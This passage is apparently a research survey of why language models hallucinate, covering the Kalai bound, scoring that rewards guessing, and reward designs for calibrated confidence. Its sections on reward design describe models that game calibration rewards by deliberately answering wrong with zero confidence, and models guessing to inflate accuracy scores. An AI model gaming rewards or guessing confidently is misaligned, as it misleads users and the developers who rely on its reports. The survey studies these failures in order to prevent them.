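$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

which holds with at least 99% probability. Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by $N$.

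Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 0.20. Subtracting the two corrections, about 0.005 and 0.015, shows that a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong on at least 18% of questions drawn from the same mix of people. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, this minimum falls to about 8%, because the sampling correction is larger. Einstein's birthday doesn't add to the minimum in either case, since it appears many times.

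In a supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to this limit. It memorises every birthday it has seen, and for anyone else it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the example, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. This explains why adding "I don't know" to the corpus doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers abstain, and writers abstain when they lack the information, not when the model does. People who write obituaries, for example, usually know the date of birth, so they rarely abstain.

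The single-occurrence argument fits some hallucinations better than others. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues attribute these inventions to poor models, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but the theory is then compatible with a high error rate whether or not the facts are rare. It predicts a minimum error rate for rare facts but much less about common ones.

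Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from zero to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about zero to about 50%. The bound allows this slower rise because miscalibration rose too. They then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make the models overconfident about them. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, as one would expect if calibration and truthfulness can conflict. The coefficients varied between models. The study is also not a fully independent check, because the two reviewers listed by the journal have the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

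### Is pretraining at fault?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the assumptions of the original 2023 theorem, which counts any statement the source could produce as a "fact" and treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be one. Under these assumptions, they prove that hallucination depends on innovation, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model can't hallucinate without innovating, and if it innovates it will almost certainly hallucinate. Calibration matters only because it forces a model to innovate when the source can produce many statements missing from the training data. A badly calibrated model that innovates also hallucinates. Repeating training examples probably helped in Miao and Kearns's experiment because it moved probability back to statements the models had seen.

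The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for knowledge that follows rules. A model that has learned addition can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala limit their claim to arbitrary facts. The newer theorem about classification doesn't need the assumption, but it is useful only where the model classifies badly, so applying it still requires showing that truth and falsehood are hard to tell apart in the case at hand.

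Pretraining pushes a model to assert things it doesn't know. Suppose the corpus always gives a date when it mentions someone's birthday. If a model doesn't know the birthday and puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know", spreading the rest evenly over 365 dates, its log loss is about 10.5, compared with 5.9 for a model that spreads all its probability over the dates. Abstaining therefore raises the loss unless the writers in the corpus abstained too.

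The theorem does not imply that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues deny that it is. They point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator, programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. The theorem is best understood as a limit on models that imitate how often people assert things. Pretraining may even give a model what it needs to abstain. If it gives a different date each time we ask for someone's birthday, that disagreement is a sign that it doesn't know.

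### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Models can learn to abstain, but they still guess, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how the field grades them. Accuracy, like correctness-only reward in training, gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, rates chat replies from 1 to 10, and under its guidelines an admission of ignorance could score below a reply that contains factual errors.

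The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, depends on how errors are scored. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns a point and an error loses one, it scores −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini scores −0.05. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini was no less knowledgeable.

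This makes a stronger case that the incentive exists than for its effect on hallucination. Benchmark scores influence which models and methods developers choose, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much hallucination results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes without separating them empirically.

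### A penalty with an announced threshold

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, and give zero for abstaining. If the model's probability of being right is $q$, the expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so abstaining is better.

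| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score, 60% sure | Expected score, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. Averaging such scores over many values of $t$ gives a proper scoring rule, which developers can use to score a model's stated confidence.

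Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, used in several school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, in the benchmarks that developers already care about. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best when it is high and a bolder one when it is low. Stating the penalty allows a single model to score best in every case, by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by that penalty.

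One test on SimpleQA used four leading models of early 2026 and a simple method for reducing hallucination. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives average scores before and after adding this check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
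| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A penalty for wrong answers encourages the check, which scoring by accuracy alone discourages. The penalty has this effect even when the question doesn't state it, so the case for stating it rests on other benefits. One is that all four models had higher starting scores when the question stated the penalty. Another is that the same benchmark can also ask for best guesses. Kalai and colleagues report that the check helped in that case too, but with no penalty they used a different version, which chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

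### Would new benchmarks be enough?

Stating a threshold does not make a model follow it. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so never answering would have scored higher. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

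Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent across thresholds. A model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. Without the extra line, up to 40% of a model's questions received combinations of decisions that no model with fixed beliefs could produce by following the thresholds. The models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct, so not knowing their chances was not the only problem.

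*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty rose, and that telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, Gemma 3 27B did abstain more when its confidence was lower or the threshold was higher. It gave its confidence too little weight, since one extra percentage point of confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

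A defender of open rubrics can reply that these models weren't trained to follow thresholds, and that changing the benchmarks is meant to give developers a reason to train them. This is fair, but the training may be difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier failed attempts to train one model for many thresholds. One group blamed the noise from constantly changing targets, and another argued that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every penalty. A 7-billion-parameter model that Moon trained on two thresholds didn't follow others consistently. Training on four made it answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test fixed in advance, mainly because its choices about which questions to answer often didn't match the rule.

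Benchmarks are only one of the incentives to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people whose preferences train reward models often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Wei Xing, in an essay on the OpenAI work, argues that users want confident answers too, and that checking for uncertainty takes more computing than guessing. In the SimpleQA experiment, for example, each checked answer needed two attempts and a comparison. A new scoring rule would make the extra computing worthwhile on a leaderboard, but not necessarily in a product.

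Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge in the *Nature* article that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model that follows stated confidence thresholds perfectly would still have to infer, when none is given, that a wrong guess about an elevator's capacity matters more than one about an acronym.

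## How to reward honest confidence without rewarding wrong answers

A model that states how likely its answer is to be right doesn't have to infer how certain the user needs to be. If it gives an answer a 60% chance of being right, someone looking up an acronym can accept it, while someone checking an elevator's capacity can look elsewhere. This helps only if the percentage is accurate, and rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't train it to state accurate percentages.

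Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $c$. The expected correctness-only reward is $p$, whatever $c$ is. A wrong answer scores zero whether the model was 5% or 99% sure of it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in this objective therefore discourages confidence in wrong answers. The stated confidence may still change during training, because the same network produces both it and the answer, but the reward does not steer that change.

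### Subtracting the Brier score

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence from the usual reward. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (c - a)^2.$$

They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. A right answer given at 60% confidence earns $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$, and a wrong one loses 0.36. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

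$$E = p\,[1 - (1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

In the last form, the term $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when $c = p$, so the average reward for a given answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. That leaves $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most. An honest 60% answer earns 0.36 on average, an honest 30% answer earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

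The square also rewards a model for giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that gets 65% of questions right earns an average of 0.4225 per question if it always states 65%, and 0.65 if it states 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one.

One drawback is that RLCR gives little reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected correctness-only reward but only 0.0075 to the expected RLCR reward. RLCR also discourages overconfident guesses without teaching a model to abstain. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, a guess with a 1% chance of being right, reported with 1% confidence, still scores slightly higher on average.

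### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Training on the Brier score alone rewards honest confidence, but it can also favor deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, has an expected score of −0.24. Gibberish given with zero confidence scores 0, the highest possible score. A model can write gibberish for any question, but it can't always find an answer that is certain to be right, which would also score 0 if given with full confidence.

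Adding a reward for correctness does not always solve the problem. With 1 point for a right answer plus the log score, written as a negative number, the expected reward for an honest answer is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is about −0.19, again lower than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The table compares the expected rewards for honest confidence under four schemes.

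| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus log score | Correctness plus twice the Brier score | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking. When the reward is correctness plus the log score, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error only if its chance of being right is above about 0.65. A model could therefore get the most reward by answering easy questions properly and deliberately getting the rest wrong. Its overall accuracy might still rise during training, which would make the problem hard to notice.

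Real models exploit these loopholes in some settings but not others. In a guessing game that Damani and colleagues built to test this, a model trained with correctness plus the log score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. The same reward caused no such collapse on their main question set. Tan and colleagues found the selective kind when they doubled the weight of the Brier score. Their questions were about a set of documents, some of which were missing. Accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone.

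### Conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this problem. They set the reward to $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, where $f$ and $g$ are smooth functions of the stated confidence $c$, and they impose three conditions.

Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence $c$, $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one, and $p$ the probability that the answer is correct. Interpretability requires $f$ to rise with $c$ and $g$ to fall. Proper scoring requires the expected reward, $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$, to be highest at $c = p$ for every $p$. Best effort requires the expected reward for an honest answer to rise with $p$. Weak versions of these conditions allow ties. Correctness-only reward satisfies the weak versions because it never rewards a wrong answer more than a correct one. It fails the strict versions of interpretability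 and proper scoring because the reward is the same at every confidence.

Their theorem reduces the conditions to a short test. A reward satisfies all three weak conditions exactly when there is a function $m(c) \ge 0$ such that

$$f'(c) = (1-c)\,m(c), \qquad g'(c) = -c\,m(c), \qquad f(0) \ge g(0),$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as confidence approaches zero. If $m$ is positive everywhere, the reward also satisfies the strict conditions. (Tan and colleagues write the theorem with $h = -m$.)

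The proof takes only a few steps. For proper scoring, the slope of the expected reward must be zero at $c = p$ for every $p$, which forces $f'$ and $g'$ into the ratio $(1-c)$ to $-c$. The slope at any other confidence is then

$$p f'(c) + (1-p) g'(c) = m(c)\,(p - c).$$

This is never negative when the stated confidence is below $p$ and never positive when it is above, so no report earns more on average than the honest one. The derivative of the honest reward $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$ with respect to $p$ is $f(p) - g(p)$, because the other terms cancel. For best effort to be optimal, a right answer must therefore earn at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, $f - g$ is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check the condition there.

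The Brier score alone fails because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1, while a wrong one earns 0. The log score fails because its penalty for that right answer is infinite, so no fixed bonus for correctness can offset it. With a bonus of 1 and a weight of $k$ on the Brier score, a right answer at zero confidence earns $1-k$, so $k$ can be at most 1 if the right answer is to earn no less than the wrong one. RLCR uses $k = 1$. A lower weight would penalise miscalibration less but reward progress on hard questions more. At $k = 0.5$, raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds about 0.029 to the expected reward, nearly four times as much as under RLCR.

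The log score is usable if its weight is small and the model can't state a confidence of zero. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.5%, which prevents the model from gaming the reward. The penalty for an unconfident right answer has to be limited, but the penalty for a confident wrong answer doesn't. For example, the reward with $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$ has no lower bound, but it passes the test because both functions are zero at zero confidence.

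Tan and colleagues mainly add a simpler test and an explicit recipe for building new rewards to the work of Damani and colleagues. They present their theorem as more general because the bonus for correctness can vary with confidence, but any pair $f$ and $g$ can be rewritten as a constant bonus minus a scoring rule, the form that Damani and colleagues had already analysed.

Tan and colleagues prove that interpretability follows from proper scoring, so it adds no further restriction. They use it to show that rounding does little harm. If a model can state only certain percentages, one of the two nearest to its true chance is still the best choice.

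### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

The choice of $m$ also determines how much each kind of miscalibration costs. Stating $c$ when the true chance is $p$ loses, on average,

$$\int_p^c m(x)\,(x-p)\,dx.$$

For RLCR, $m$ is always 2, so the loss is $(c-p)^2$, which penalizes errors in either direction equally. If $m$ is larger at high confidences, the loss penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size. If $m$ is larger at low confidences, the reverse is true.

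Tan and colleagues define a family of rewards for each case. In the overconfident family, $m$ is proportional to $1/(1/k + c)$, and in the underconfident family it is proportional to $1/(1/k + 1 - c)$. A larger $k$ gives a more extreme position in the range. The table shows the average loss from misstating a 70% chance by 20 percentage points in either direction.

| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
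|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident family, $k=1000$ | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Overconfident family, $k=4$ | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfident family, $k=4$ | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| $f = c$, $g = c + \ln(1-c)$ | 0.047 | 0.130 |

Correctness-only reward is at the overconfident end because the first family approaches it as $k$ grows. Every other reward in the table is maximised only by honest confidence. A reward's lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence matters when a model can't reach that optimum, perhaps because it is too small or the optimisation is difficult. A developer who considers overconfidence the more dangerous error can then choose a reward from the lower rows.

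### Averaging over risk thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive such rewards from the penalties with announced thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They have the model state a confidence $c$ instead of giving it a threshold $t$, and a fixed rule withholds the answer whenever $c$ is below $t$. They then average the score over all the thresholds a user might have.

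They first rescale the scores so that none is infinite. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns $2t-1$. The break-even point is still at $p = t$, because answering earns $2(p-t)$ more than abstaining on average. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, abstaining at all of them averages zero. A stated confidence of $c$ releases the answer at every threshold up to $c$, so the expected reward is

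$$\int_0^c 2(p-t)\,dt = 2pc - c^2.$$

This is exactly the RLCR reward. It also explains why a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, answering at every threshold below 0.6 earns a total of 0.36. Stating 80% would lose 0.04 of that, because the model would also answer at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, where a 60% chance isn't high enough. Stating 40% would lose the same amount, because the model wouldn't answer at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, where answering is worthwhile. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* proves the same identity.

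Other ways of weighting the thresholds give other proper scoring rules. Concentrating the weights near 0 and 1, but leaving out the extreme ends, gives a form of the log score. This version can't be gamed, because right and wrong answers both earn zero at the lowest allowed confidence. *BAS* (2026), which proposes a measure for evaluating models, averages the original penalty $t/(1-t)$ without rescaling it. With evenly spread thresholds, this gives $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$, the last reward in the table above. Weighting all thresholds equally therefore doesn't define a single rule, because rescaling the score at each threshold changes how much that threshold counts.

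Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every reward satisfying their weak conditions is a weighted average of threshold penalties, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers. The weight at threshold $t$ is $(1-t)\,m(t)$. Choosing a confidence reward therefore means deciding how much weight to give users with different tolerances for error.

### Scoring the confidence tokens directly

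Reinforcement learning treats a confidence percentage like any other generated text: the model samples one, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to produce it again. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses supervised training, with a loss that accounts for every percentage the model might have stated.

The model first answers a question, and a checker marks the answer right ($a=1$) or wrong ($a=0$). At the point where the model would write its confidence, the method reads the probabilities it gives to the tokens 0 to 100 and rescales them to add up to one. With $q_i$ for the probability of token $i$ and $c_i = i/100$ for the confidence it states, the loss is

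$$L = \sum_i q_i\,(c_i - a)^2.$$

Li and colleagues call this the tokenised Brier score. It is the Brier score the model would receive on average if it sampled its confidence from those probabilities. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected loss is

$$p(1-p) + \sum_i q_i\,(c_i - p)^2.$$

The model can't reduce the first term by changing its confidence. The second term is smallest when the model puts all the probability on the token nearest to $p$, such as 67 for a chance of two in three. Spreading the probability over several tokens adds to the loss, even if the average is right. For example, when $p$ is 0.7, a model that states 50% half the time and 90% the other half has an extra loss of 0.04.

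Training a model to state its confidence by ordinary imitation would require a target percentage for every answer, and nobody knows the right percentages. Earlier methods estimated them from accuracy on similar questions, agreement among repeated answers, or another model's judgement. ConfTuner requires only a label marking each answer right or wrong.

It also avoids the direct incentive to answer badly, although it uses the Brier score without a bonus for correctness. The answer is already fixed when the loss applies, and no term in the loss makes a wrong answer more likely. But the loss doesn't train the model to answer better either, and changes to the shared network may alter its answers as a side effect. Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation within reinforcement learning. They applied a Brier reward only to the text after the answer, and this prevented the collapse into wrong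 answers.

Wu and colleagues consider another way to measure a model's confidence without asking it to write a percentage. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. If the reward depends only on correctness and the critic is trained with a squared-error loss, its best prediction is the probability that the answer is right.

### What the theorems assume

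These results assume that the checker's verdicts are correct. If an answer is right 80% of the time but the checker rejects a quarter of right answers because of their wording, the confidence with the highest expected reward is 60%, so the model learns to predict the checker's verdict. This matters little for arithmetic, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites a test on general questions in which a rule-based checker had an AUROC of only 0.61 against human judgements, and a model used as a checker had 0.69. Damani and colleagues restricted their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers to limit these errors.

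The theorems also take $p$ as given. An answer already written is either right or wrong, so $p$ means its chance of being right given what the model can work out. A reward can encourage a model to report that estimate and perhaps to improve it, but it can't supply information the model lacks. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best under RLCR by always stating its average accuracy.

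The theorems also don't guarantee that training will reach the optimum. The RLCR reward $2pc - c^2$ is negative whenever $c$ is more than twice $p$. A model that states 90% confidence on questions it gets right 30% of the time earns −0.27 on average, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Lowering its confidence to 30% would be better still, and at any fixed confidence above zero, being right more often still raises its reward. But the guarantee against gaming only compares policies that report their confidence honestly, and an overconfident model doesn't start with such a policy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) identifies a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration, and recommends optimising the two separately.

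The training algorithm can also change which stated confidence is rewarded most. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division pushes models towards overconfidence when they forecast uncertain events, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

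Suppose an event has an 80% chance and all the sampled forecasts are close to 80%. Under the log score, the forecast gets an upward push of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ when the event happens and a downward push of $1/0.2 = 5$ when it doesn't. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two pushes cancel and the forecast stays at 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two pushes the same size, so the forecast rises above 80% because the upward push is more frequent. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two outcomes and proves that subtracting the average preserves the honest target, while the division generally shifts it. Damani and colleagues leave the division out, as do Tan and colleagues.

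The same step explains why Wu and colleagues failed when they first tried to train a model on one announced threshold at a time. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, most groups of responses contained only one or two different rewards. If half of a group's answers are right and half are wrong, the division turns their rewards into 1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error was 1 or 9. The training signal then no longer reflects the size of the penalty, which was supposed to make the model more careful at higher thresholds.

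## What calibration training has achieved in experiments

RLCR subtracts the Brier score from a correctness reward. In theory, a model earns the most reward under RLCR by reporting its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues tested how close training brings a real model to that optimum. They trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning, one with a correctness-only reward and one with RLCR.

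The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where finding the answer requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the needed paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. The copy trained with RLCR wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally its confidence.

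### Results on HotpotQA and elsewhere

The researchers tested both copies on 1,000 new HotpotQA questions, each with both useful paragraphs. They also used six datasets unlike the training data, covering factual questions, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. The table includes a third option, in which a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier estimates how likely the correctness-only model's answers are to be right.

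| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

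RLCR cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training on correctness alone reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model's answers improved. The model still got 37% of the questions wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it stated 100% confidence every time. The base model's average confidence was already about 93%. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the extra confidence raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

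A model could match RLCR's ECE of 0.03 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If it stated 62% for every answer, it would have an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was lower, at 0.21, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers, though not a great deal. Its AUROC was 0.69, which means that a wrong answer got higher confidence than a right one in roughly three out of ten comparisons. Still, the model had learned more than its average success rate in training. Two thirds of the training questions lacked some of the evidence and none of the test questions did, so a model that always stated its training average would have been underconfident on the test.

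The classifier is a fairer comparison for RLCR than the correctness-only model, which had no training in stating confidence. The classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA. On the other datasets its ECE was also close, but it was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for RLCR's advantage on those datasets: the written analysis, the need to keep adjusting confidence as the model improves, and the use of one network for both tasks.

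The researchers changed the prompts to test how much the written analysis improves calibration. Without it, RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other datasets. Asking the correctness-only model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other datasets. So the analysis helps, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement. Dropping the analysis also cut RLCR's average HotpotQA response from 249 tokens to 113, close to the correctness-only model's 92.

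An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. It means that the model's stated confidence on those questions differs from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average.

### Mathematics and the cost of a warm-up

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. Correctness-only training raised accuracy on three mathematics tests from 56.1% to 72.9% and gave an ECE of 0.26. RLCR reached 72.7% with an ECE of 0.10. The separate classifier had the same ECE as RLCR but a higher AUROC (0.78 against RLCR's 0.67), so its confidence scores better separated correct from incorrect answers on familiar mathematics. On five datasets from other fields, ECE was 0.45 for the base model, 0.49 after correctness-only training and 0.25 after RLCR.

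The analyses that RLCR produced for mathematics were generic and seldom referred to particular steps of a solution. To improve them, the researchers added a short round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They took 500 of the base model's solutions, had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write an analysis of each one, and trained the base model to imitate these analyses. This gave the best calibration of any version, with an ECE of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on the other datasets. But accuracy on the other datasets fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 47.8% for the untrained base model. The researchers suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities.

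### Why the base model did so badly

The base model's ECE of 0.53 does not contradict the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that base models are well calibrated when they answer briefly, because the two studies measured different probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers and counted how often each meaning came up. Damani and colleagues took one answer and read the percentage the model wrote beside it.

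When the base model failed to write a percentage, as it often did, the researchers appended an unfinished sentence about its confidence and let the model supply the number. Pretraining rewards a number that resembles what people write after such a sentence, and people's numbers have no connection with how often the model is right. A model could therefore answer "Paris" in 60% of samples, be right on 60% of the questions where its answers are similarly divided, and still write "95%" every time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same gap between answer frequency and stated confidence within individual base models.

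The base model also reasoned before answering, and the theory of semantic calibration does not predict good calibration when a model does this. Some of RLCR's improvement may therefore come from connecting the written confidence number to information the base model already had, but how much is unclear.

### Other rewards and an independent rerun

*Rewarding Doubt*, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, scores a model's stated confidence with a log score whose extreme values are cut off. Tan and colleagues say it treats accuracy as secondary. Their own experiments show the danger of leaving accuracy out of the reward when training also changes the answers. With the ordinary log score as the only reward, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets.

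Wu and colleagues trained the post-trained Qwen3 4B model on mathematics with a reward equivalent to RLCR's. They also tried reading confidence from the critic, the second network that learns to predict the reward. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA. Calibration is measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME ECE | BeyondAIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
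|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before this training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Trained to state confidence | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Confidence from the critic | 39% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On mathematics, the small trained model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did. Training the same model only for correctness left it with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56, so changing the reward made a large difference. The critic was best calibrated on mathematics but did worse than stated confidence on SimpleQA.

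Wu and colleagues' headline comparison uses another measure, the logarithm of how much abstaining improves the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. One version of their model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. When a fixed rule withholds every answer whose confidence is below the threshold, this measure simplifies to

$$\log\frac{\text{average confidence in right answers}}{\text{average confidence in wrong answers}}.$$

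The small model's confidence was therefore about 2.2 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones, compared with about 1.2 times for GPT-5. Halving every confidence would leave the score unchanged, so it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not calibration. A higher score also doesn't mean fewer errors per right answer. Averaged over the thresholds, GPT-5 gave about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, and the small model gave about 1.4.

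The SimpleQA results are a weaker success than the researchers suggest. They describe their model's calibration error as comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. It matches Gemini's 0.45, but Grok's was lower, at 0.31. The trained model was right on about 6% of the questions while stating an average confidence of around 50%. Stating 6% every time would have left almost no calibration error. Training on mathematics helped the model rank its factual answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its stated confidence remained far too high.

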